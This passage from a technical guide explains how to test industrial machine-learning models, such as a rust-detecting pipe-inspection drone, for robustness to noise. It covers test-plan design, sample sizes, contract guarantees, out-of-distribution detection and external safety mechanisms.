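Direct damage includes repairs, cleaning and emergency response, but not lost production. The council uses the classes to decide how strict the requirements for a whole model should be, and it assumes for simplicity that accidents are always likely. To rank single candidates, the team has to add the likelihood itself, from weather records and maintenance logs:

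extra misses per year = corroded pictures per year × share affected × rise in miss rate.

Suppose the drone takes 500 pictures of corroded pipe a year. If rain affects 8% of them and raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points, it causes 8 extra misses. If dim light affects 30% and raises the miss rate by 5 points, it causes 7.5, so the two deserve about the same attention. Brown primer needs a separate ranking because it causes false alarms rather than misses. Suppose the drone also takes 20,000 pictures of sound pipe a year, and 2% of them show primer. If primer raises the false-alarm rate by 40 points, engineers make 160 more unnecessary checks a year.

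The team can estimate the rise in the miss rate with a quick trial, setting one candidate at a time to its worst value on a few hundred pictures. Rough figures are enough because they only decide the order of testing. A candidate that could lead to a class I accident should stay in the test however rare it is. Under the council's checklist, a team that can't collect enough data for such a case records what it will check individually when it tests the whole system.

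### Levels and combinations

The team next chooses the levels of strength at which to test each candidate. Two levels would show whether a candidate does harm, but not whether the harm grows steadily or sets in suddenly, as it did in the steel test of Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya. Three levels are a common compromise. The first is the best condition the plant can expect, and the third is the worst the model has to handle.

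| Candidate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, pixels | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Light, electrons per pixel | 20,000 | 2,800 | 400 |
| Flights since lens cleaning | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Water on the pipe | Dry | Damp | Running |
| Paint | Usual grey | Lightest brown primer | Darkest brown primer |
| Rusty streaks, share of surface | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The light levels are spaced by equal ratios because the range is wide. If the middle level were 10,200, halfway between the ends, the team would learn little about dim pictures.

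Six candidates at three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If it takes half a day to wet the pipe, dirty the lens and fly for each combination, testing them all would take a year. Under the council's checklist, a team can test a sample when there are too many combinations, and should use a mathematical rule to choose the sample when the quality requirements are high. One such rule is pairwise coverage, which JDLA gives as an example in its contract handbook. It requires every level of each candidate to occur at least once with every level of every other candidate.

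Taguchi's L18 array meets this rule with 18 runs, or nine days of work. Each six-digit code below is one run, and its digits give the levels of the six candidates in the order of the table:

- 111111, 122222, 133333, 211223, 222331, 233112
- 312132, 323213, 331321, 113322, 121133, 132211
- 212313, 223121, 231232, 313231, 321312, 332123

In run 211223, for example, the blur is 1 pixel, the light is bright, the lens is clean, the pipe is damp, the primer is light brown and streaks cover 20% of the surface. The levels of any two candidates can be paired in nine ways, and each pair occurs in exactly two runs.

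The plan does not cover every combination of three or more candidates. Any three candidates have 27 combinations of levels, so 18 runs leave out at least nine. The run with all six candidates at their worst, 333333, is also missing, and a careful team would add it as a nineteenth.

### Reading a main effect

A candidate's main effect is the average change in the result when the candidate moves from one level to another. In the L18 plan, the team averages the six runs at each level of blur and compares the three averages. Each level of every other candidate occurs twice in each group of six, so the other main effects cancel out.

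A smaller plan with invented miss rates illustrates the arithmetic. It tests three candidates at two levels each, in four runs instead of the eight needed to cover every combination.

| Run | Blur | Light | Lens | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight | Bright | Clean | 4% |
| 2 | Slight | Dim | Dirty | 8% |
| 3 | Strong | Bright | Dirty | 10% |
| 4 | Strong | Dim | Clean | 22% |

The average miss rate is (10 + 22)/2 = 16% with strong blur and (4 + 8)/2 = 6% with slight blur, so the main effect of blur is 10 points. The same calculation gives 8 points for dim light and −4 points for a dirty lens, which makes it look as if dirt helped the model find rust.

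A more plausible explanation is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one candidate depends on the level of another. Suppose dirt has no effect, and dim light adds 4 points to the miss rate when blur is slight but 12 points when blur is strong. This interaction appears in the calculation as an effect of dirt, because the lens is dirty in exactly those runs where only one of the other two candidates is at its worse level. If dirt did add 4 points, the interaction would cancel that effect and dirt would appear harmless.

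The L18 array has the same weakness in a milder form. It spreads each interaction between two three-level candidates over several other columns, so the interaction slightly distorts several main effects instead of heavily distorting one. The team still cannot separate these interactions from the main effects. Six candidates form 15 pairs, whose interactions take 60 numbers to describe, but after the team has calculated the overall average and the main effects, the 18 results are enough to estimate only five more numbers.

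The team can check for interactions in two ways. One is to use the main effects to predict the result of a combination outside the plan, such as 333333, and then run it. If the result is much worse than predicted, some candidates reinforce each other. The other is to test all nine combinations of the two strongest candidates. Blur and dim light are an obvious pair for this, since both weaken the contrast of small rust spots.

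### Disturbing the data or the equipment

Engineers can inject noise in software or on the real equipment. Software is much faster. If the model takes 0.02 seconds per picture, running all 729 combinations on 1,140 pictures each takes less than five hours, so a software-only test does not need an L18 plan. Software also sets each level exactly and leaves everything else in the picture unchanged, whereas on a real flight the sun moves while the crew changes the filter.

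How well software imitates a disturbance depends on the cause. A constant offset in a thermometer is easy to imitate, because the software only has to add a number. A loose vibration sensor is harder, because the looseness changes fast vibrations more than slow ones and may cause rattling at certain speeds. Water on a pipe changes colour, gloss and reflections together, so it makes more sense to hose down a real pipe than to imitate the effect in software. Some disturbances are too dangerous to create in a running plant. For example, a technician can loosen a sensor on a spare pump, but should not loosen one on the agitator of a reaction tank.

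The council's checklist asks whether the team has examined the validity of its simulator and of any artificially altered data, but does not describe how. One way is to record the same items three times. For example, the team photographs 300 stretches of pipe with the drone held still, photographs them again at a known speed, and blurs copies of the still pictures in software. It can then make the following comparisons:

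- **The disturbance itself.** The team subtracts the still picture from each disturbed one, after aligning them, and compares the average, the spread and how strongly neighbouring pixels change together. For signals, it also compares how much of the disturbance is fast and how much is slow.
- **A classifier's ability to tell them apart.** The team trains a second model to distinguish real from artificial disturbance. If it is right about half the time on new pictures, it has found no difference. If it is right 90% of the time, the two differ visibly.
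- **The perception model's errors.** The team checks whether both versions cause the same errors on the same items.

The last comparison matters most, because the classifier may pick up a difference that has no effect on the inspection. Suppose the model is right on 93% of the artificially blurred pictures and 88% of the really blurred ones. It gets 21 stretches wrong only with real blur and 6 only with artificial blur, and a split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason is that many cameras read out their rows one after another, so real motion also skews the picture. If so, the team should add the skew to the software. Increasing the artificial blur until the rates match could produce the same error rate from a different cause, and the rates might not match at another speed.

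It makes sense to test many levels in software and check the worst few candidates on the equipment. The equipment test matters more if the developers trained the model on artificial noise, because the model may have learned to handle that particular noise generator.

### How many inputs a test needs

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, describes the basic comparison. The team measures performance on a reference dataset and on datasets with changed conditions, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the drop is acceptably small. For two separate groups of inputs, the number needed in each is about

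*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two correct-answer rates. The value *z*₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For a fall from 98% to 96%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058/0.0004, or about 1,140 inputs per condition. A fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,840, because results vary more when errors are more common.

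The inputs have to be independent, so ten pictures of the same pipe, or ten noisy copies of one picture, do not count as ten inputs. If errors on pictures of the same pipe have a correlation of 0.2, a team taking ten pictures of each pipe needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many pictures, or about 3,200 from 320 pipes.

Testing the same items under both conditions usually takes far fewer items than testing a separate group under each. Most items are right both times or wrong both times, and only the others contribute to the difference. Suppose the disturbance spoils the answer on 2.5% of items and corrects it on 0.5%. Accuracy still falls by 2 percentage points, but about 590 items are enough, instead of 2,280 split between two groups. The saving depends on the model making errors on largely the same items in both conditions. If its errors under the two conditions were unrelated, the paired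 test would need about 1,140 items, each tested twice.

The L18 plan also needs fewer pictures. Each level's average combines six runs, so 190 pictures per run give 1,140 per level and 3,420 in total. Testing the candidates one at a time would take 14,820 pictures, with 1,140 for each of 13 conditions (one reference and 12 changed). This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because most L18 runs contain several disturbances, which lowers the correct-answer rate and makes the results more variable.

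Comparing twelve candidates with a reference can also produce false findings. If no candidate is harmful and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The team can repeat the test on new items for every candidate that appears harmful, or use a stricter threshold from the start, which raises the number of inputs per condition from 1,140 to about 1,990.

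### Misses, false alarms and the pass mark

Misses and false alarms need separate samples because they need separate figures. On a line where 1% of castings are defective, a sample of 1,140 includes about 11 defective ones, far too few to measure a miss rate. Detecting a rise in misses from 5% to 10% takes about 430 defective castings per condition if each condition is tested on a different group. Finding that many through normal production would mean inspecting about 43,000 castings per condition, so the team has to collect defective parts deliberately.

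JDLA's handbook recommends deciding the mix of test data in advance, for example half good and half defective parts. Accuracy depends on this mix. A model that misses 10% of defects and raises false alarms on 3% of good parts is 93.5% accurate on the balanced set and 96.9% accurate on a line with 1% defects. The miss and false-alarm rates do not depend on the mix, as long as the collected defects resemble those on the line. If the team collects mainly large, obvious defects, the measured miss rate will be too low.

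The pass mark has to be in writing before the test begins. "The model must be robust to blur" is too vague to test. A usable version is "At a smear of 2 pixels, the miss rate is at most 3 points higher than at 0.5 pixels." The rule should also account for sampling error, because otherwise a small test is easy to pass. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98 of 100 reference pictures and 93 of 100 disturbed ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy runs from about −1 to 11 points, so a serious loss is quite possible. If the rule requires the upper end of the interval to be below 3 points, the vendor can pass only with enough data.

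### Three levels of stability requirement

The plant guideline takes its stability requirements unchanged from the first edition of AIST's guideline. Stability here means the model responds to an input much as it does to a nearly identical one in its training data. The required level depends on the possible harm, how far people check the model's answers, and how binding the performance targets are.

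| Level | Typical case | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only scratches or minor damage are possible and the model merely supplies information to a person, or the performance targets are best-effort | Record its methods against overfitting |
| 2 | The same harm is possible and a person confirms the model's decisions, or the performance targets are mandatory | Also record tests on slightly altered data, including training data with a little added noise |
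| 3 | A detailed safety assessment assigns the model a safety function of the lowest grade | Also give a formal guarantee of stability for slightly altered data |

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. To counter this, developers can use cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. They can also use regularisation, which commonly penalises large weights.

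The pipe drone is hard to place in the table. Nobody checks the pictures that the model passes, so if a leak could do even minor harm, the council usually requires the detailed safety assessment. Depending on the result, the model is assigned level 2 or 3, or the owner has to redesign the system. The council does not allow machine learning to perform safety functions above the lowest grade.

None of the three levels by itself covers new conditions. If every training picture shows a dry pipe, every part of a cross-validation also contains only dry pipes, and adding a little noise to the pictures does not add any wet ones. A formal guarantee, such as the one from randomised smoothing, applies only within a small distance of a given picture. The council's advice on stability for plants that often add products assumes that their new data mostly lie near the training data. This is reasonable for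 a new size of the same part, but pictures of a new alloy with a different colour and gloss may lie far away. A team can therefore meet the level 3 stability requirement and still need the test of listed candidates to get any evidence about rain.

A contract that cites one of these levels should also name the edition, since AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023) is already the fourth.

### What a contract can promise

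JDLA's handbook has a table of 50 items that an owner and a vendor could agree on. Item 29 is to list the noise candidates that affect the model, by selecting error factors and analysing their effects. Item 28 is that noise candidates do not markedly degrade the model's performance. The two items carry very different risks for the vendor, because item 29 requires work to be done and item 28 requires a result.

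A vendor can promise to draw up the list, but JDLA says the vendor cannot guarantee that the search results are valid. It can prove that it held the workshops, read the logs and measured the effects, but not that the list is complete.

The promise in item 28 is riskier. JDLA distinguishes quality at the end of development, measured on test data, from quality in use. It considers a guarantee of quality in use impossible in principle, because real inputs differ from the development data. Even in a closed factory, it says, nobody can specify every cause of variation in advance and collect data for it. No vendor can therefore responsibly make an unrestricted promise that noise will not degrade the model. A vendor can make a narrower promise that names the candidates, the levels, the test data and the largest acceptable loss. As with other numerical targets, the parties can set the largest acceptable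 loss after a first trial. JDLA also counts an arrangement as a guarantee if the vendor has no duty to reach a figure but is paid only if the figure is reached.

The handbook's example for crack detection has a useful form: at a stated image resolution or better, the model finds a stated percentage of cracks above a stated width. For the drone, an agreement in this form could contain the following:

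- The vendor tests the six candidates at the listed levels and reports misses and false alarms for each.
- On the agreed test pictures, the vendor keeps the rise in misses at a 2-pixel smear below 3 points.
- The owner cleans the lens at least every ten flights and keeps the drone on the ground in snow.
- The two sides agree in advance who pays for testing and retraining when someone finds a new candidate.

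They also have to decide who does the measuring. According to JDLA, the vendor often does it because the work requires programming skills, but the owner can instead give suitable test data to a third party. Using a third party also keeps the test pictures out of the training set.

The March 2026 framework from AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ is better suited to promises that change during a project. Each requirement has separate fields for whether the parties have agreed on it and whether the model fulfils it. A requirement moves from "agreed" to "fulfilled" only after one side has supplied evidence and both have checked it. The parties can enter provisional figures and replace them after a trial, as long as they record who changed what and why. This eases the problem of fixing figures too early, but quality in use remains just as hard to guarantee. The initiative plans to try the framework on real or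 nearly real projects in the 2026 financial year.

Its worked example is a model that detects people for automated vehicles, so the thresholds below show the format and are not suitable for a plant.

| Requirement | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| Overall mean average precision | At least 90% |
| Mean average precision at night | At least 85% |
| Misses in important classes | At most 0.5% |
| Difference in recognition rate between conditions such as night, season and region | At most 3% |
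| Alert for drift | When performance falls by 5% or more |

A separate limit for low light is a good idea, because an overall average can hide poor results at night. The example also sets a written limit on the operating environment by excluding rain and snow that severely reduce visibility. But the thresholds do not fit together well. A model with 90% overall and 85% at night meets the first two requirements but fails the fourth if the parties use the same measure for it. The example also sets no separate limit on false alarms.

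The limit on misses does not specify how many defective items to test. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses at most 0.5% of defects, a plant needs about 600 independent defective items with no misses, or about 950 with one miss. A plant that finds ten defective parts a month would take five years to collect 600, so it may have to accept a looser limit or keep a second inspection after the model.

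## What the list misses and how it is caught in operation

Suppose the drone flies in spring and a film of yellow pine pollen covers the pipes. Pollen is not among the team's twelve candidates, so nobody has tested the model on it. JDLA argues that nobody can specify every cause of variation in advance, even in a closed factory, which would make such gaps unavoidable. It adds that a team cannot prove from its collected data alone that a robustness test covers everything.

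A list of causes is useful even though nobody can finish it, because causes differ greatly in frequency and people tend to think of the common ones. Suppose a plant has 40 causes of disturbed input, and the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A team that lists only the 12 most common covers 73% of all disturbed inputs. The list also makes the other causes easier to find. If the model misjudges a picture even though blur, light and every other listed condition were normal, an unlisted cause is a likely explanation.

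The objection holds for the remaining 27%. Each of these causes is rare, and the plant has no training pictures or rules for them. The team therefore needs an estimate of how much the list misses and a way to catch it in operation.

### Estimating what is missing

The team can make an early estimate of how many candidates are missing by comparing the separate lists that people wrote before the first meeting. If one engineer listed 20 candidates, another listed 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the second engineer found half of the first one's candidates. If she also found half of all candidates, there are 30 in total. The merged list has 25, so about five are missing. This is the capture–recapture method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. The estimate is usually too low because engineers tend to think of the same obvious candidates, such as rain, and miss the same obscure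 ones, such as pollen.

Once the system is running, the team can estimate how often unlisted causes will occur, which matters more than their number. It logs every disturbed input with its cause and applies the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of logged events and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 2,000 events include six such kinds, the chance is 6/2,000 = 0.3%.

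Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula by leaving out one event at a time. Removing an event from the log leaves none of its kind among the other 1,999 only if it was the sole event of that kind, which is true of six of the 2,000 events. Software testers already use the estimate. *STADS* (2018) applies it to the risk that a testing campaign has overlooked something, and traces the estimate to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes.

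If each event has a 0.3% chance of being a new kind, a plant that logs 400 events a year has a 70% chance of encountering at least one new kind within the year.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) show in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that the estimate is slightly too high on average, which is the safer direction. A single estimate can still be too low. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples. They also warn that the log must have a line for each real encounter, because if it has only one line per kind, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%.

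The formula assumes that events are independent and come from a process that does not change. Plants violate both assumptions:

- **Events cluster.** A leaking vent may spoil 40 pictures in a row, so a new kind never appears as a single event and the estimate comes out too low. In *Just Wing It* (2024), Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj show that when a process tends to stay in its current state, this error can persist however long the log becomes. It helps to count episodes instead of pictures. If the 2,000 pictures come from 200 episodes and 12 kinds occurred in only one episode each, the chance that the next episode is of a new kind is about 6%.
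- **Conditions change.** An estimate from a summer log applies only to similar summers, and it lapses when the plant changes its camera, supplier or product. The team then has to start a new log.

The result also depends on how finely the team divides the kinds. "Rain" may have occurred 300 times, but "light rain at dusk on a galvanised pipe" only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates this with 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Classifying them by activity gave 14 states, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the estimated probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. A plant should therefore fix its categories before counting, preferably so that each has a single remedy.

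The log contains only events that somebody noticed. If the model passes a rusty pipe under pollen, nobody looks at the picture. An engineer should regularly check a random sample of the passed pictures, because otherwise the estimate leaves out the events that lead to misses.

### How a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs

A detector of out-of-distribution inputs judges each input as it arrives. A common type uses the model's internal features, which are the numbers that one of its later layers computes from a picture. It works in four steps:

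1. After training, the software runs every training picture through the model and stores its features.
2. When a new picture arrives, the software computes its features in the same way.
3. It measures the distance from these features to the nearest stored ones, for example to the fifth nearest.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the picture as unfamiliar.

Developers set the threshold using familiar pictures that they kept out of training. If 95% of those pictures have a distance below 1.8, a threshold of 1.8 rejects 5% of good inputs.

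Another type of detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from their average relative to their usual spread in each direction. This method assumes that familiar features form a cloud of a certain shape. The simplest detectors use the model's own confidence in its answer, but confidence scores of this kind exist only for classifiers. *PGTuner* (2025), a tool for tuning database searches, uses nearest neighbours instead because its model predicts a number. A model that estimates wall thickness also predicts a number, so it can't use these confidence scores either.

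### Unfamiliar inputs caught and good inputs rejected

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more good ones. Suppose the distances of familiar pictures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and those of unfamiliar pictures follow the same distribution shifted up by 2. The AUROC is then 92%, but the detector still misses many unfamiliar pictures at any practical threshold.

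| Familiar pictures rejected | Unfamiliar pictures caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 76% |

The drone in the earlier example takes 20,500 pictures a year. Rejecting 5% of them causes 1,025 false alarms. If another 200 pictures are unfamiliar, the detector catches 128, so only about one alarm in nine is correct.

Published tests also show detectors missing many unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested its detector on 6 to 9. The AUROC was 89.2%, but when the detector accepted 95% of familiar digits, it also accepted 44.3% of unfamiliar ones. *RankOOD* (2025) compares detectors on small everyday photographs at the same acceptance rate for familiar inputs. Four common detectors accepted 44% to 51% of unfamiliar pictures that resembled the training data and 30% to 33%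 of clearly different ones, and two others did much worse.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to sort pills and metal nuts by type of defect. They tested whether detectors flagged ink marks, which were not in the training pictures. The table gives the AUROC for ink similar in colour to the pill or nut and for ink that was not.

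| Detector | Pills, similar ink | Pills, different ink | Nuts, similar ink | Nuts, different ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 93.3% | 86.2% | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.9% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 58.3% |
| Model's own confidence | 78.5% | 78.3% | 58.8% | 45.3% |

The ink that stands out was harder to detect in every case, although one would expect the opposite. Anthony and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the 40 detectors they tested, mainly on medical images. They suggest that colour changes move the features in directions that already vary a lot among familiar pictures, so detectors that discount those directions also discount the ink. For a rust model, this could mean that yellow pollen is harder to detect than brown mud.

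The industrial figures are rough because they come from only 16 pictures of inked nuts and 18 of inked pills. They are also optimistic because they use each detector's best settings, which a plant could not identify without examples of the unfamiliar input. The ranking of detectors is also unreliable. On ink of a different colour, nearest neighbours was the best of ten published detectors for pills and the worst for nuts.

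### Why no detector works for everything

Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether better algorithms could remove these limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar examples approaches the best possible detector as the number of examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm can do this if the unfamiliar inputs may be anything.

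The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Two plants might have identical training pictures of grey carbon-steel pipes. If most new grey pictures at the first plant show stainless steel under the same paint, the best detector there rejects grey pipes, while at the second plant, where hardly any do, the best detector accepts them. The algorithm receives the same training pictures at both plants, so it has no basis for building different detectors.

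Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can fail when the two groups do not overlap. In that case, a standard type of neural network can learn only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are so many possible pictures that this is little practical help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so they do not depend on choosing a threshold. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, which turns several, but not all, of the negative results into positive ones.

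These theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but a detector can still be useful for particular kinds of input. The 2022 results include cases where learning is possible, such as images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. The team's list supplies unfamiliar inputs for testing a detector. The drone team can choose a detector and its settings using pictures of snow and steam, test it on insulated pipes, and then repeat this with each kind held out in turn. The held-out results give a fairer idea of how well the detector would handle pollen.

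### Simpler checks on sensors and cameras

Many disturbances are easier to catch with fixed rules, which are also easier to explain and test. A range limit rejects readings outside the written operating environment or the sensor's scale. A rate limit rejects changes too fast to be physically possible. If a tank can warm by at most 3 °C a minute, a jump from 54 to 95 °C in one minute must be an error, but a drift of half a degree a minute passes the check. A reading that stays exactly the same for an hour suggests a stuck sensor.

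Comparing redundant sensors can reveal offsets and drift. If two thermometers each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 °C. With one comparison a minute, an alarm limit of three standard deviations, or 4.2 °C, causes about four false alarms a day. Averaging ten readings at a time lowers the limit to 1.3 °C and reduces false alarms to about one every two or three days. When two sensors disagree, comparing them with a third usually reveals which one is wrong.

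The team can place a reference target, such as a grey card with a sharp black line, at the edge of a camera's view. Suppose the card normally has a brightness of 180 levels and each pixel has noise of 3 levels. The average over 400 pixels varies by only 0.15 levels, so a 2% dimming of the lamp, or 3.6 levels, is easy to notice. The line blurs if the lens loses focus and shifts if somebody knocks the camera. A drone can photograph a target at its landing pad before and after each flight, which would reveal a dirty lens but not blur from a gust during the flight.

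| Check | Measurement noise it catches | Out-of-environment inputs it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | Large spikes, readings at the end of the scale | A process outside its written limits |
| Rate limit | Sudden jumps | Sudden upsets in the process |
| No-change check | Stuck sensors | None |
| Redundant sensors | Offset, drift or a stuck value in one sensor | None, because all the sensors follow the process |
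| Reference target | Dim lamp, blur, moved camera | Haze or steam in front of the target |
| Plant records | None | Excluded materials, start-up, new products |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Disturbances that make the features unusual | New conditions that make the features unusual |

Combining checks can distinguish a sensor fault from an unexpected process condition. If the written limit is 150 °C and one thermometer reads 152 °C while its neighbour reads 148 °C, a sensor is probably wrong. If both read 152 °C, the process has probably left its operating environment.

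None of these rules would catch the pollen. The landing-pad target would look normal, and the plant's records would list the pipe as ordinary painted steel. Only the out-of-distribution detector or a random check by an engineer might find it.

### The model and the safety mechanisms outside it

The Liaison Council distinguishes the model from two kinds of protection. An external safety mechanism runs alongside or after the model and uses fixed logic to limit or overwrite its output, for example by blocking values that fall outside a set range or contradict another system. An independent safety system, such as an interlock that shuts down a reactor, keeps the equipment safe whatever the model receives, calculates or recommends.

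Suppose a model sets the flow of cooling water to a reactor. An external mechanism could refuse any setting below 40% of full flow. An interlock with its own thermometer could stop the feed at 170 °C, even if the model and the external mechanism both failed. If all three shared one sensor and it stuck, all three would fail, so the council's diagram shows a separate input for each.

The council requires that engineers be able to assess an external safety mechanism with established functional-safety methods. A range limit can meet this condition, but an out-of-distribution detector that relies on a neural network's features probably cannot. The council also considers it difficult at present to make a system more reliable by combining several machine-learning models. An out-of-distribution detector is therefore a useful addition, but a plant should not treat it as the safeguard that permits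 a weaker model. More general models still need outside safeguards. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, checked 324 robot models against 149 industrial criteria, and even the best met only a fraction of them.

### What happens after an alarm

The team has to decide in advance what the system does when a check fails. The council gives the example of operating automatically when the model and another system agree, and asking a person when they disagree. For the pipe drone, a rejected picture should count as "not inspected", so the stretch of pipe it shows stays on the work list until someone photographs it again or looks at it.

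Handing over to a person works only if that person has enough time to respond. An engineer can look at a rejected pipe picture the next day. But if a reactor can overheat in three minutes and an operator needs ten to understand the alarm, the system has to move to a safe state by itself, for example by cutting the feed. The number of alarms matters too. The drone's 1,153 alarms a year come to four or five per working day. One engineer can manage that many, but may start dismissing them unseen because eight out of nine are unjustified.

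The person also needs to know why the system raised the alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* shows the user the nearest training examples from the predicted class and from other classes. In its example, a network trained without any 8s classified an 8 as a 3, although the nearest examples showed that the image was closer to the 2s. In the pollen case, an engineer would see the yellow pipe next to the grey ones closest to it in the model, and could recognise the cause at once.

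The engineer then adds pollen to the list with its class, plausible range and expected effect, as for the original candidates. The team saves the unprocessed pictures, because JDLA's checklist includes a mechanism for recording data that can only be collected in real operation. The checklist also includes keeping outliers out of training. The team can do both if the software sets unusual pictures aside until somebody has identified and labelled them. The team can then add the pollen pictures to the next training set and leave out any from a broken camera.

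The team can train the model to handle pollen or have someone wash the pipes before spring flights. If it retrains the model, it should also repeat the tests for all the earlier candidates, since training on one disturbance can make a model worse at handling another. JDLA's checklist includes keeping any drop in performance from retraining within a preset limit and, if the model updates automatically, having a mechanism to check that the change is acceptable. If the drop exceeds the limit, the plant can keep the old version in service and send inspectors to the yellow pipes until the pollen has washed off.
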